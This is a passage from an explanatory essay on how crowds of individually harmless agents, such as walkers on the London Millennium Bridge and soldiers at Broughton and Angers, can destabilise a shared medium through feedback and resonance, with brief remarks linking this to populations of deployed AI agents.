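# Hazards that arise from many harmless agents acting through a shared medium

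## How a crowd can be dangerous when none of its members is

A crowd can be dangerous even when each member is harmless. People walking normally have made a footbridge sway so much that some had to hold the rail, and trading programs following ordinary rules have helped drain a market's liquidity within minutes. Examining the walkers or programs one at a time would have revealed nothing wrong.

### The terms

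An *agent* is one acting member of a population, such as a walker, a driver, a trading program, a device on a power grid or one running copy of an AI model. Agents like these seldom deal with each other directly. Instead, they act on and respond to a *shared medium*, such as a bridge deck, a lane of traffic, a market price or a message board. *Coupling* is the influence that agents have on one another, and in these crowds most of it passes through the medium. For example, when a walker leans on a bridge deck, the deck moves a little, and a stranger forty metres away shifts her feet in response.

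An agent is *individually benign* if it causes no appreciable harm when it acts alone in the same medium. The medium must be the same because walking harmlessly along a pavement doesn't show how someone would walk on a deck that moves.

Most media settle after a disturbance, as a floor stops shaking after a jolt. *Damping* is the rate at which a medium loses the energy of a disturbance. A car's suspension has much more of it than a wine glass, which can ring for several seconds after it is struck.

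*Feedback* is an effect of the agents on the medium that changes how the agents then act. Jenkins (2011), in *Self-oscillation*, a review of vibrations that drive themselves, calls feedback positive when it encourages a departure from the resting state and negative when it discourages one. A thermostat uses negative feedback, while a microphone held too near its own loudspeaker howls because of positive feedback. The economists Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, give two conditions for danger from feedback, that individuals react to their environment and that their actions affect it. They distinguish the shocks that such a system generates and amplifies itself from outside shocks, such as storms or earthquakes.

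A *threshold* is the value of a quantity above which the behaviour of the whole changes in kind. The quantity is often the number of agents, in which case the threshold is called the *critical number*.

### Weight, random pushes and pushes in time

Weight is the simplest thing that adds up in a crowd. A hundred people on a deck weigh a hundred times as much as one person, whatever each is doing, so the load grows in proportion to N, the number of agents.

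Pushes are different because they have a direction and a moment, so two pushes can cancel. Suppose two people each shove a boat to the left or right at random, equally hard. Of the four equally likely outcomes, two give a double shove and two give nothing. The usual measure of typical size is the root mean square, which is the square root of the average of the squared outcomes. In units of one shove, the squares are 4, 4, 0 and 0, their average is 2, and the root of 2 is about 1.41. Two people pushing at random therefore typically push as hard as 1.41 people pushing together. Independent pushes help each other as often as they hinder, so N people pushing at random typically produce √N times the push of one person.

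Barker (2005), in *Footbridge Pedestrian Vibration Limits*, did this calculation for people crossing a bridge, treating each as a smooth wave of the same size with its own timing. The typical response to ten people is 3.16 times the response to one person; for a hundred people it is 10 times, and for five hundred about 22 times. The assumption that strangers keep their own time seems fair for people walking on firm ground. Barker cites observations of 1,200 people on footbridges in which 4 per cent of the sample were pairs in step for at least ten paces; the observers saw one group of three in step and none larger, which is roughly what chance would give. The square root of the number of people, N, gives only the typical response. On rare occasions nearly all the pushes coincide, and Barker notes that the multiplier for that maximum is N itself.

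If the agents push together every time, the rare maximum becomes normal. A hundred people pushing in step have a hundred times the effect of one person, and ten times the effect of the same hundred pushing at random. This second ratio grows with the crowd, reaching a hundred for ten thousand people. Measured in energy, which is proportional to the square of the motion, it is already a hundred for the crowd of a hundred. *Synchronisation* means that agents come to act at the same moment, through a common signal or by influencing each other, and it can multiply a crowd's effect without adding anyone to it. The effect is greatest when the shared rhythm matches the frequency at which the structure would swing if left alone. Each push then arrives while the structure is already moving that way, and the response builds up, which is called *resonance*.

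Real crowds fall somewhere between the two rules. In *Vibration serviceability of Helix Bridge, Singapore*, Brownjohn, Reynolds and Fok had groups of people jump on a new footbridge, and found that five well-coordinated jumpers shook it about as much as forty construction workers who kept poor time. This is close to what the rules predict, since five people in time count as 5 and forty at random count as 6.3. But the five produced only about twice the response to one jumper, so the rules overstated the effect of both groups, even though they got the comparison between them roughly right. French design guidance, which the same engineers applied to the bridge, assumes that everyone in a very dense crowd walks at exactly the bridge's own frequency but with random timing. It counts N people as 1.85 times the square root of N people in perfect step, so a crowd of a hundred counts as 18.5.

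### Feedback and the condition Ng = d

In all of these sums the agents push in the same way whether the medium moves or not. Now let them respond to it.

Two people stand on a raft, one pushing it to the left and the other to the right, each with a force of 10, so the raft stays still. Then something nudges it to the left, and each person keeps their balance by shifting their push one unit to the left. The forces are now 11 to the left and 9 to the right, which leaves a net force of 2 in the direction the raft is already moving. If a hundred people push at random moments, their original pushes of 10 tend to cancel because they point with the motion as often as against it, but the one-unit shifts always point with the motion and add up to 100.

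The sideways forces of people walking on a bridge do not necessarily cancel when they are out of step. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, call the argument that they must cancel intuitive but erroneous. They trace how an imbalance arises between two walkers with mirror-image gaits, whose sideways forces are equal and opposite until the deck moves under them. The regular part of each push tends to cancel, but the responses to the deck's movement add up because every walker is responding to the same movement. In a crowd of N agents, this combined response grows in proportion to N even when no two agents act at the same moment.

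A force that acts along the direction of motion puts energy in, as anyone who has pushed a swing knows. So there is a balance to draw up. Take a disturbance that holds 1,000 units of energy, and let the medium lose d units of it each second. Let each agent, by its response, return g units each second. With N agents the net change per second is Ng − d. While Ng is below d, the disturbance dies. Once Ng is above d, it grows. The threshold lies at

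Ng = d,

and the critical number is d divided by g. Belykh and colleagues write the same condition in terms of damping: each walker adds, on average, a small negative amount to the damping of the bridge, and at the critical number the total passes through zero. Beyond that point the medium has *negative damping*, which means that it gains energy from being disturbed.

The condition does not depend on the size of the disturbance. Low and Burnton's *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation* explains why for a bridge. If the motion doubles, the energy lost to damping quadruples. The walkers' force rises with the speed of the deck, so the energy they put in, which is force times speed, also quadruples. The ratio of the two is unchanged, so the critical number of walkers is the same for small and large disturbances, at least until the motion is large enough to change how people walk.

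In round numbers, d = 100 and g = 1, so the critical number is 100. The loss and the return are both proportional to the remaining energy, so the disturbance shrinks or grows by a fixed percentage each second.

| Agents | Energy returned per second | Energy lost per second | Net change per second, out of 1,000 | What the disturbance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | −100 | halves in 7 seconds |
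| 1 | 1 | 100 | −99 | halves in 7 seconds |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | −50 | halves in 14 seconds |
| 99 | 99 | 100 | −1 | halves in about 12 minutes |
| 101 | 101 | 100 | +1 | doubles in about 12 minutes |
| 110 | 110 | 100 | +10 | doubles in just over a minute |

A single agent changes the outcome by one per cent, too little for anyone to notice, and is benign by any sensible standard. The fiftieth and hundred-and-first agents do exactly the same thing as the first.

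The first 99 agents reduce the damping from 100 to 1, but people on the medium can see only its motion, and with 50 agents a knock still dies away within a minute or so. If small knocks arrive all the time, from gusts of wind for example, the motion settles at the level where damping removes energy as fast as the knocks add it. That level is proportional to one over the square root of the damping. The typical motion is therefore 1.4 times that of the empty medium with 50 agents, twice as large with 75, and about three times as large with 90. If the empty medium trembles by a millimetre, 90 agents bring it to about three millimetres. With 110 agents the motion has no level to settle at, though someone who plotted the earlier figures and extended the curve by eye would expect perhaps four or five millimetres.

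Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an article by two engineers from the firm that designed and repaired the bridge, concludes that good performance below the critical number of agents is no guide to what happens at that number. It also says that there is no evidence of the effect below that number. By the arithmetic above, this second claim is a little too strong, because the effect can be detected earlier, though only by measuring the damping. An engineer who knocked the medium with 25, 50 and 75 agents present, and timed how long each disturbance took to fade, would find the damping falling in a straight line towards zero and could estimate the critical number from that line.

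Crossing the threshold may not produce any visible change either. A medium at perfect rest has no disturbance to amplify, so a crowd above the critical number can stand on it without setting it moving until something else does. Low and Burnton report that in tests for the Millennium Bridge, the swaying did not always begin as soon as the number of walkers passed the limit, as if people's steps stayed random until the movement reached some level. They advise designers to assume that something will always trigger the swaying.

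Once feedback starts the motion growing, each cycle adds an amount proportional to the motion already there, so the growth is exponential. Jenkins contrasts this with resonance driven by an outside beat, where even an undamped structure gains only the same amount of motion each cycle. The exponential growth continues until the motion is large enough to change the balance between feedback and damping. On a footbridge, this can happen when people can no longer walk normally and stop adding to the sway.

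Real agents differ, and g is an average across them. If sixty agents return 2 units each and forty take out half a unit each, the average is 1 and the critical number is the same as before. Belykh and colleagues found combinations of walking pace and bridge frequency at which walkers steady the bridge, but the destabilising effect was much larger over the range they studied. The critical number also depends on the medium. With twice the damping, it takes 200 of the same agents to reach the threshold. A remedy can therefore target the medium, the agents' responses or the size of the crowd.

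### Overloading and the bad actor

An overloaded floor is a more familiar danger that also arises at some definite number of people. But the load acts on the floor whether people move or stand still, and until the floor is damaged, its sag is a fair guide to the load, since twice as many people produce about twice the sag. A feedback hazard can arise far below the load that a structure can bear. Danielsson and Shin point out that the Millennium Bridge could easily carry the weight of its opening-day crowd. A feedback hazard also disappears if the agents stop responding to the medium, even if all of them remain.

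The other familiar danger is a single bad actor, such as a saboteur, a reckless driver or a faulty machine. Removing it makes the rest safe. In a crowd of 101 with a critical number of 100, removing two agents also ends the growth, but any two will do, and an investigator could have found nothing beforehand that set those two apart. Safety checks still often look for a bad actor. Brownjohn and colleagues describe how engineers traditionally checked footbridges for vertical vibration by imagining one "bad man" who walks at exactly the wrong pace. They call sideways crowd motion a fundamentally different problem, one of stability and energy supply. Danielsson and Shin similarly complained that financial supervision looked at each institution on its own and neglected the system.

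Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will interact once in use. This raises the question of whether threshold hazards are more likely in deployed populations of AI agents than in any single model. Eight cases bear on this question: the walkers on the Millennium Bridge, soldiers on suspension bridges, jumping crowds in grandstands, traffic jams without an obstacle, flash crashes among trading algorithms, devices with identical settings on a power grid, pricing algorithms competing in a market, and populations of language-model agents in experiments. Soldiers and jumpers keep time to a beat, so the force of N people grows in proportion to N, rather than to the square root of N as it would if their timing were random. For the walkers in London, on the best current evidence,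 the danger depends on whether Ng exceeds d, where g is the amount by which each walker reduces the bridge's damping and d is the damping of the empty bridge.

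## The London Millennium Bridge, 2000

The Millennium Bridge is a 333-metre footbridge across the Thames that links the Tate Modern gallery on the south bank with the area around St Paul's Cathedral. The engineering firm Arup designed it with the architects Foster and Partners and the sculptor Anthony Caro. It is a very flat suspension bridge, whose cables rise only 2.3 metres over the 144-metre central span.

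### Opening day

The bridge opened on 10 June 2000. Two Arup engineers reported in Ingenia that up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with up to 2,000 on the deck at once. When large groups crossed, the deck swayed sideways more than the designers had expected. The south span swayed at 0.77 hertz (cycles per second) and the central span at 0.49 hertz, or about one full swing every two seconds. The north span swayed on fewer occasions, at 1.05 hertz. The movement died down whenever the crowd thinned or stopped walking, so weight alone was not the cause.

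*Damper Retrofit of London*, a paper from the company that made the dampers for the later repair, puts the strongest sideways acceleration at a quarter of gravity. People found it almost impossible to walk, and many held on to the handrails, which kept the swaying from growing further. Fewer people were allowed on the bridge the next day, but the shaking still came back from time to time, and the bridge closed on 12 June. A cap on a crowd, or on the number of AI agents in use, works only if it is below the critical number.

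Arup explained in *Introducing the Millennium Bridge*, a public statement after the closure, that two separate Arup teams and another company, Mott MacDonald, had each analysed the design. All three then repeated their analyses. Apart from the swaying, the bridge behaved as calculated. It met every applicable code, but the codes did not cover this kind of movement. Engineers knew that soldiers marching in step could endanger a bridge, as they had at Broughton in 1831 and Angers in 1850, but assumed that the small sideways pushes of strangers walking at their own pace would largely cancel out.

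### How a walker pushes a moving deck

A walker's left foot lands slightly to the left of the body's centre, so the leg slants and pushes the deck down and a little to the left. About half a second later, the right foot pushes it down and a little to the right. The sideways push is roughly a tenth of the vertical one. Someone who takes two steps a second completes one left-right cycle each second, so the sideways push repeats at about 1 hertz.

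Belykh and colleagues treat the leg as a rigid strut, so the sideways push depends on the sideways distance between the foot and the body's centre of mass. For their average walker, who weighs 76.9 kilograms and has an effective leg length of 1.17 metres, each centimetre of distance adds about 6.4 newtons of push, roughly the weight of 650 grams.

Suppose one such walker is on the left foot and another is on the right, each with the foot 4.7 centimetres out to the side. The first pushes the deck left and the second pushes it right, each with 30 newtons, so the net sideways force on the deck is zero. The deck then slides one centimetre to the left, carrying both feet with it while the walkers' bodies lag behind. The first walker's foot is now 5.7 centimetres out and pushes left with 37 newtons, while the second walker's foot is only 3.7 centimetres out and pushes right with 24. The net force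 on the deck is now 13 newtons to the left, the direction it is already moving.

If the same feet stayed planted as the deck swung back, this extra force would oppose the return and remove all the energy it had added. But by then each walker has put down the other foot, at a new distance from the body, and the deck's new movement again changes the walkers' pushes in a way that reinforces it. The walkers therefore add energy to the bridge, even though neither has changed pace and they are on opposite feet.

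This picture works best when the bridge and the walkers have similar rhythms, and it leaves out where people choose to put the next foot. A person whose body is moving sideways steps further out to that side to stay upright. Belykh and colleagues simulated a deck moving six millimetres to either side at 0.4 hertz. They found that walkers took energy out of the bridge if they judged their sideways speed against the deck, but put energy in if they judged it against the fixed surroundings. Laboratory walking tests with virtual reality provide limited evidence that people use the fixed surroundings. *Determinants of pedestrian mediolateral foot placement in walking* (2025) confirms that people place their feet according to the body's sideways speed, and reports that both the movement of the floor and what people can see affect the width of their steps. The push along the deck's motion is therefore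 an average over many steps and many people.

### Arup's tests and force law

After the closure, Arup found that existing descriptions of the effect gave no figure for the force. It commissioned tests of people walking on moving surfaces at Imperial College and the University of Southampton, and in July 2000 it put 100 people on the bridge. The Independent reported that overhead cameras followed them and that some wore electronic switches in their shoe soles to record each step. Arup also set up shaking machines in case the walkers did not make the bridge wobble enough.

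From the measured motion of the bridge, the engineers calculated the force that the crowd was applying. It followed a simple law:

F = KV,

where F is the average sideways force from one walker, V is the sideways speed of the deck, and K is a constant. Low and Burnton put K at about 300 newton-seconds per metre (Ns/m). If the deck is moving at ten centimetres a second, each walker pushes it along with an average force of 30 newtons. If the deck is still, this part of the force is zero, so a test of the same people on solid ground would not have revealed it.

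The tests also showed that the effect has no lower frequency limit. At 0.48 hertz, the slowest motion tested, people walked in a snaking path, as they do on a ship in a swell, instead of slowing their steps to match the deck. Arup expected no effect above about 1.3 hertz, which is faster than people normally walk.

*Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (Abdulrehem and Ott, 2008) describes a test that Arup ran on the north span in December 2000. Arup used its own employees as the crowd and added them in groups while an instrument on the deck recorded its sideways acceleration. The deck barely moved for most of the test. Then the swaying grew abruptly, and people had to leave the bridge so quickly that the motion never reached a steady level. *Foot Force Models of Crowd Dynamics on a Wobbly Bridge* (Belykh, Jeter and Belykh, 2017) puts the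 onset at about 165 walkers, so a group of 50 or 100 would have completed the test without trouble.

### The critical number

Belykh and colleagues wrote the balance between the bridge and its walkers as

total damping = c₀ + Nσ̄,

where c₀ is the damping of the empty bridge, N is the number of walkers, and σ̄ (sigma-bar) is the average amount that one walker adds. In most conditions σ̄ is negative. The total reaches zero at the critical number,

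N = −c₀ / σ̄.

This is the condition Ng = d from the raft example, with the damping of the empty bridge in place of d and −σ̄ in place of g. The walker's contribution has three parts. The first is the change in sideways push when step timing stays the same, as in the example of the two walkers. The other two come from changes in step timing and in the walker's forward motion. In the simulations, the first part contributed most to starting the swaying.

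Belykh and colleagues used 29,251 Ns/m for the damping of the empty bridge. If, for illustration, each walker adds −177 Ns/m, the total damping is slightly positive with 165 walkers and negative with 166.

| Walkers | Total damping (Ns/m) | Total damping if the empty bridge had twice as much (Ns/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,251 | 58,502 |
| 100 | 11,551 | 40,802 |
| 165 | 46 | 29,297 |
| 166 | −131 | 29,120 |
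| 200 | −6,149 | 23,102 |
| 330 | −29,159 | 92 |
| 331 | −29,336 | −85 |

The sway grows very slowly just above the threshold. In these simulations the moving part of the span has a mass of 113 tonnes, so a small sway would take about twenty minutes to double with 166 walkers and about 25 seconds with 200. In the real test a new person joined about every seven seconds on average, so dozens more people could step onto the deck before anyone noticed that the crowd had passed the critical number.

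Doubling the damping of the empty bridge moves the tipping point from the 166th walker to the 331st, without any change in how people walk. Arup repaired the bridge by adding fluid-filled and tuned-mass dampers. *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) reports that these raised the damping above 20 per cent of critical. Critical damping is the level at which a disturbed bridge settles without swinging past its resting position. The bridge reopened in February 2002.

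The figure of 177 is close to what Arup's law implies. Walkers near the ends of a span move less than those in the middle, so they push less, and their pushes have less effect on the span. For people spread evenly along a simple span, Low and Burnton's formula halves K to allow for this, which gives 150 Ns/m per walker. The damping of the empty bridge is less certain. The 29,251 Ns/m figure is about 2 per cent of critical damping, while Abdulrehem and Ott took 0.75 per cent as realistic for the same bridge. With their value, Arup's formula gives a critical number of 73 walkers, less than half the crowd at which the deck began to sway in the test. One possible reason, which Low and Burnton suspected, is that people do not respond fully to very small movements. The match with the 165 walkers in the real test therefore illustrates the formula but does not confirm it.

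### Three simulated crowds

Belykh and colleagues simulated the gradual test with three kinds of walker. They added walkers one at a time, every 20 seconds in one set of runs and every 10 seconds in another, up to 275. The walkers varied in weight, leg length and pace, and they could affect each other only through the deck.

In the first model, each walker steps at their own fixed times and can change only where the foot lands, so walkers cannot synchronise. In the second, a sideways lurch slightly changes when the next foot lands, so weak synchronisation is possible. In the third, walkers change feet whenever their body passes through its central position, so they easily synchronise with the deck.

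In all three models, the swaying began to grow rapidly at about the point where the total damping crossed zero. In the first model, where walkers cannot fall into step, the swaying grew without limit. That is unrealistic, because real people stumble or grab a handrail, but it shows that walkers can make a bridge unstable without falling into step. In the third model, the walkers fell into step only after the deck was moving noticeably, and the swaying then levelled off. In most runs, the changes in people's steps limited the motion, though in extreme cases they made it worse.

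The walkers were most dangerous when the bridge swung somewhat faster than they walked, rather than at the same rate. The critical number was lowest when the bridge swung about 1.3 times as fast in the first two models, and 1.1 times as fast in the third.

### Did the crowd fall into step?

Arup first proposed that people had fallen into step with the deck because doing so felt more stable, and named the effect synchronous lateral excitation. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams, McRobie and colleagues, 2005) developed this idea with mathematics originally meant for fireflies and neurons. In the model, every walker has a natural pace, and the movement of the deck pulls each person's steps towards its own rhythm. In a small crowd, the pull is too weak to overcome the differences between people. At the critical number of walkers, swaying and synchrony appear together,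 and each strengthens the other. The model reproduced the December test, although the researchers had estimated the strength of the pull from Arup's crowd tests. They had also looked at film of the opening, which showed people stepping in synchrony, according to The Cornell Daily Sun (2005).

Four days after the opening, the physicist Brian Josephson offered a rival explanation in a letter to The Guardian, writing that the problem had little to do with walking in step. He blamed "what people do as they try to maintain balance" and compared it to several people standing up at once in a small boat. Belykh and colleagues agree, and argue that any synchrony usually follows the instability. They re-examined the film and saw heads and upper bodies swaying with the deck, but no proof that feet were landing together. In the records of the London bridge, the crowd's sideways force was in time with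 the deck's motion while its vertical force remained random, which is hard to reconcile with people walking in step. There is evidence of synchrony on some other bridges. On the Toda Park Bridge in Japan, for example, researchers estimated from video that up to a fifth of the crowd was walking in time with the deck.

The frequencies also count against synchrony as the cause. To fall into step with the central span at 0.49 hertz, people would have had to walk at about half their normal pace. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd set off two sideways movements at once, and neither matched the average walking rhythm. The critical number of walkers, at which swaying begins, does not help distinguish between the theories, because Abdulrehem and Ott's version of the synchronisation model and Arup's force law both give 73 for the same bridge.

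The researchers have not divided into fixed camps. Allan McRobie, a Cambridge engineer, attributed the wobble to synchronised walking in *Millennial wobbles* (2000), and later co-wrote both the 2005 paper and the 2021 paper that disputes it. The University of Bristol announced the 2021 work in *The London Millennium Bridge wobble finally explained*, which said that Arup, the engineers who fixed the bridge, had been right all along. Arup was right about the force law and the dampers, but it had also told the public that people were adjusting their pace to the bridge.

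Work since 2021 has strengthened the balance explanation but has not quite ruled out synchrony. Czaplewski and Bocian (2025), in *Structural lateral dynamic stability requirements due to pedestrian loading*, review an experiment in which people walked on a treadmill that moved from side to side. The movement noticeably pulled the timing of their steps back and forth in only 5 of 137 tests, and nobody locked into step with it. They conclude that synchrony is unlikely to have a central role, though they do not dismiss it. Bocian also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so this conclusion is not independent of the earlier work. The synchrony explanation is still repeated elsewhere. *Phase Transitions with Coupled Lasers Array, PhD Research Summary* (2025) describes the bridge as the first observed case of crowd synchrony, and *Introducing the Physics of Complex Systems through Videogames* (2026) recommends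 it to teachers as an example of synchronisation.

The choice between the theories affects which bridges engineers consider safe. Belykh and colleagues warn that a bridge with a natural frequency of 0.4 hertz may well be at risk. Such a bridge would need no protection if swaying could begin only when people fell into step, because hardly anyone walks that slowly. According to Czaplewski and Bocian, the proposed guidance for the next European design codes still assumes synchronisation.

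### Why years of good behaviour prove little

Tests with walkers on the Pedro e Inês footbridge in Portugal support Arup's warning that a bridge's good behaviour below the critical number of people does not predict its behaviour at that number. The bridge's greatest sideways acceleration was 0.2 metres per second squared with 73 people and 1.2, six times as much, with 145. Doubling the crowd would have raised the acceleration to only 0.4 if the motion had grown in proportion to the number of people, and to about 0.28 if it had grown with the square root of that number, as it does for independent pushes.

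Many bridges rarely carry large crowds on foot. The Auckland Harbour Bridge in New Zealand is a large road bridge of conventional design, unlike the slender Millennium Bridge. It swayed at about 0.7 hertz when demonstrators walked across it in 1975, and marchers shook it again in 2004 and 2022. Engineers recorded the Clifton Suspension Bridge, which opened in 1864, swaying in 2003 as people returned from a balloon festival, with a density of up to 1.1 people per square metre. The bridge now closes at the festival's busiest times. The Brooklyn Bridge swayed as people walked home during the New York blackout of 2003, and some of them felt seasick.

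Crowds had made other footbridges sway before the Millennium Bridge opened. A new footbridge at Erlach in Germany swayed strongly under 300 to 400 people, in a case reported in 1972, and the Groves Bridge in Chester swayed strongly in 1977 when it was full of spectators at a rowing regatta. Arup's engineers found that such cases had received little publicity, so most bridge designers did not know of the danger. Belykh and colleagues have since counted at least thirty bridges with the problem.

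A low critical number is easier to discover. The Squibb Park Bridge in Brooklyn, a light wooden footbridge, opened in 2013 and soon began to move alarmingly under ordinary use. Czaplewski and Bocian calculate that as few as four people walking at a normal or fast pace could have made one of its main spans unstable. After a failed repair, its owners demolished the bridge in 2019.

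## Soldiers on suspension bridges: Broughton 1831 and Angers 1850

The bridges at Broughton, near Manchester, and at Angers, in western France, both collapsed under soldiers. The soldiers at Broughton were in step, but witnesses disagreed about whether those at Angers were, and a storm had already set the deck there moving. Both bridges also had defective iron, so the soldiers were only part of the cause.

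### The collapse at Broughton

The Broughton bridge hung from iron chains over the River Irwell. John Fitzgerald, a landowner, built it in 1826. On 12 April 1831, his son led 74 riflemen back to barracks across it, marching four abreast. The men felt the deck bounce in time with their steps. Some found this funny, so they whistled a marching tune and matched their steps to the bounce, and the bounce grew.

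The first men had just reached the far bank when one of the iron towers holding up the chains fell, and a corner of the deck dropped into the river. About forty men fell into the water or got tangled in the railings. The river was only about two feet deep, and nobody died. A newspaper report reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Broughton Suspension Bridge* listed six men with broken limbs and fourteen with lesser injuries. Musée du Génie's *Angers*, a French military museum's history of the second collapse, wrongly gives forty deaths at Broughton, and the Association des Amis du Musée du Génie (2025) reprinted the figure in its bulletin. Perhaps someone mistook the forty who fell for forty dead.

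On a suspension bridge, the chains continue past the towers and down to anchors in the ground. These end sections, called backstays, stop the towers from toppling inwards. The collapse at Broughton began when a two-inch-thick bolt joining a backstay to its anchor broke, leaving nothing to hold the tower back.

### Drewry's calculation

Could the soldiers' weight have broken the bolt by itself? Charles Drewry worked this out in an 1832 book on suspension bridges, which Manchester Victorian Architects' *Suspension Bridge, Broughton* quotes at length. He put the bridge at about 43 tons and sixty men, at 180 pounds each, at 4.8 tons, or about 48 tons in all. A chain that hangs in a shallow curve pulls on its ends with more than the weight it carries, just as a nearly straight washing line pulls hard on its posts. For the curve at Broughton, the pull at each end was about 1.55 times the total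 weight. Drewry divided it between two bolts:

48 × 1.55 ÷ 2 = 37.2 tons on each bolt.

He calculated that a bolt of good iron should have borne 68.75 tons. Since the bolt broke, he inferred that the men's simultaneous stepping had added about 30 tons to the strain.

The same calculation for the empty bridge gives 33.3 tons, so the weight of the sixty men standing still added less than 4 tons to each bolt. Their stepping had to add about eight times that load to break a sound bolt.

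But the bolt was probably not sound. Drewry reported that the iron was said to be bad and that the broken surface looked grainy, like cast iron. If the bolt was weaker than he assumed, the soldiers' steps needed to add less load to break it. The table repeats his calculation for several bolt strengths and gives the number of people who could have broken the bolt just by standing on the deck.

| Strength of the bolt (tons) | Extra strain needed from the stepping of 60 men (tons) | People standing still who would reach the same limit |
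|---|---|---|
| 68.75 (sound) | 31.6 | about 570 |
| 60 | 22.8 | about 430 |
| 50 | 12.8 | about 270 |
| 40 | 2.8 | about 110 |

Even a sound bolt would have reached its limit with 570 people on the deck. That is little more than two people per square metre, far below the density of a packed crowd. After the repair, the owners propped up the bridge whenever they expected a crowd, particularly for the Manchester races.

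Drewry's sum is also uncertain because he divided the pull between two bolts, although the bridge had four chains and he wrote that a bolt held the last link of each. If four bolts shared the pull equally, each carried only 18.6 tons at rest, and the stepping would have had to add about 50 tons to break a sound one, so his figure of 30 tons is a rough estimate. Nobody measured the force of the soldiers' steps, though engineers later measured the force of crowds jumping to a beat.

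Drewry thought that a bolt of this size should never carry more than 18 tons, and by his own figures the empty bridge put nearly twice that on it. To be as strong as the chains, the bolts needed to be about three and a half inches thick. In February 1828, the engineer Eaton Hodgkinson had read a paper in Manchester on the strength of the bridge and the ways it might fail. He doubted that the backstays were as strong as the main chains and wanted them tested, but nobody tested them. Grace's Guide records that he visited the site straight after the accident and found what seemed to be a construction error near the underground end of the broken chain. Other bolts had bent without breaking. The investigation concluded that the marching had brought on the failure, but that the bolt would eventually have failed anyway.

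### Why breaking step works

Soldiers who march at a deck's natural frequency build up its motion by resonance. Suppose each step adds one unit of bounce, and the deck loses a tenth of its bounce before the next step. The bounce is 1 unit after the first step, 1.9 after the second and 2.7 after the third. It passes 6 units by the tenth step and levels off near 10, where each step only replaces what the deck has lost since the last one. At any other pace, some steps would land while the deck was moving upward and would reduce the bounce.

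The deck's bounce is proportional to the number of soldiers in step, so it would level off at 20 units with twice as many soldiers and at 5 with half as many. A marching column therefore has no critical number like the one on the Millennium Bridge. The bridge fails if the bounce exceeds what its weakest part can bear.

If the soldiers break step, their pushes no longer arrive together, and sixty men typically push as hard as about eight men in step (the square root of 60 is 7.7). On Drewry's figures, breaking step would have cut the extra strain from 31.6 tons to about 4, for a total of about 41 tons on a bolt that could bear 68.75. The bolt would have survived typical walking out of step in every row of the table, although the pushes might occasionally coincide by chance. The order to break step requires no change to the bridge, and the same number of soldiers can cross.

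Resonance is less certain at Broughton. Nobody recorded the bridge's natural frequency, so the evidence is the soldiers' own report that the deck bounced in time with their steps. They deliberately stepped with the bounce, which may have brought their pace closer to the bridge's frequency. If so, the tune and the deck both helped to set their pace.

According to Manchester Victorian Architects, the British Army responded by ordering troops to break step on weak bridges. Live Science's *Why Do Soldiers Break Stride On A Bridge?* says only that the army reportedly did so. Notices with the same instruction later appeared on many bridges, including the railway suspension bridge at Niagara Falls. Drewry thought it would be dangerous for more than 50 men to march in step over a light wire footbridge in Geneva, although its designer had allowed for 160 people on the larger span.

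The remedy came before much of the theory. In 1852, Scientific American's *Suspension Bridges* described a new paper by J. H. Rohrs on how hanging chains oscillate. The paper aimed to explain why suspension bridges broke under marching troops and gusts of wind. By then, troops and wind had both contributed to the much worse accident at Angers in 1850.

### The collapse at Angers

The Basse-Chaîne bridge at Angers opened in 1838 and crossed the River Maine in a single 102-metre span hung from iron-wire cables. *La construction des ponts sur la Loire et la Maine*, from the Archives départementales de Maine-et-Loire, reports that bridges of this kind were cheap and very light, and that several had accidents.

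On 16 April 1850, a battalion of French light infantry on its way to Algeria reached the bridge at Angers in a violent storm. A squadron of hussars had just crossed safely in the other direction, according to an 1850 news report on Dickens Journals Online. The front of the infantry column had reached the far side, and 483 soldiers were on the deck, when an anchor cable snapped a few metres underground. The cable next to it broke about a second later. One end of the deck fell and threw the men into the river with packs on their backs and bayonets fixed. According to the Musée du Génie, 222 soldiers died, or 226 in some sources, along with two toll employees.

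Accounts differ on whether the soldiers were marching in step. Lieutenant-Colonel Simonet, who commanded the column, wrote that he had made them break step, but Charles Duban, a corporal in the same battalion, wrote that they had not done so.

| | Lieutenant-Colonel Simonet | Corporal Duban |
|---|---|---|
| Where he was | On horseback on the bridge; he fell with it | With the advance guard, which had gone ahead to arrange bread and lodging |
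| When his account appeared | In a letter to a general, published in 1850 | In a memoir published in 1896 |
| Weather | Very fine until shortly before the crossing, then a tempest | Terrible since the morning |
| Music | He stopped the band | The column crossed without drums or bugles |
| Step | He broke it, as was usual on bridges | Nobody broke it, and no rule then required it |
| The deck | Heaved so much that he struggled to stay in the saddle | Was so flexible that the advance guard joked about it |

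Neither man is an ideal witness. Simonet had a reason to defend himself, since Duban says Simonet alone took the blame. Duban was probably not there to hear any order, and his memoir appeared 46 years later. He also put the battalion's losses at seven officers and about 380 men, far above the other counts.

Simonet's version seems somewhat more likely, because he wrote soon afterwards, when many survivors could have contradicted him. But an order to break step may have had little effect in such a storm. The 1850 news report says that, because of the heavy rain, the troops ignored repeated warnings to break into sections and came on in a close column. Those warnings concerned spacing, not step, but the troops' failure to follow them suggests that orders were not getting through.

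According to the Musée du Génie's summary, the official inquiry named three causes: the storm set the deck swinging, which the soldiers made worse by moving from side to side to keep their balance; the troops marching in cadence brought the bridge into resonance; and rust had weakened the cables. The museum adds that an order to break step had reportedly been given at the entrance to the bridge, and asks whether the troops had understood it. According to the engineering database Structurae (2002), which supports Simonet's account, the men were not in step and their efforts to balance increased the swinging.

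### What the order could not remove

Both men may have been partly right. Survivors said they had walked as if drunk and could barely keep from falling to one side and then the other. Men lurching with the same deck may begin to step together, even after the band has stopped and their commander has told them not to, because the deck's movement sets their rhythm.

Even if the soldiers never fell into step, they still had to keep their balance. The movements people make to balance on a moving deck can add to its sway, as they did on the Millennium Bridge, and breaking step does not prevent this.

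The invented numbers in the raft example, a push of 10 and a balance shift of 1 for each person, give an idea of the sizes of the two effects and show how they grow with the number of men on a moving deck.

| Men | Combined push of steps in time | Typical push of steps out of time | Combined balance shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
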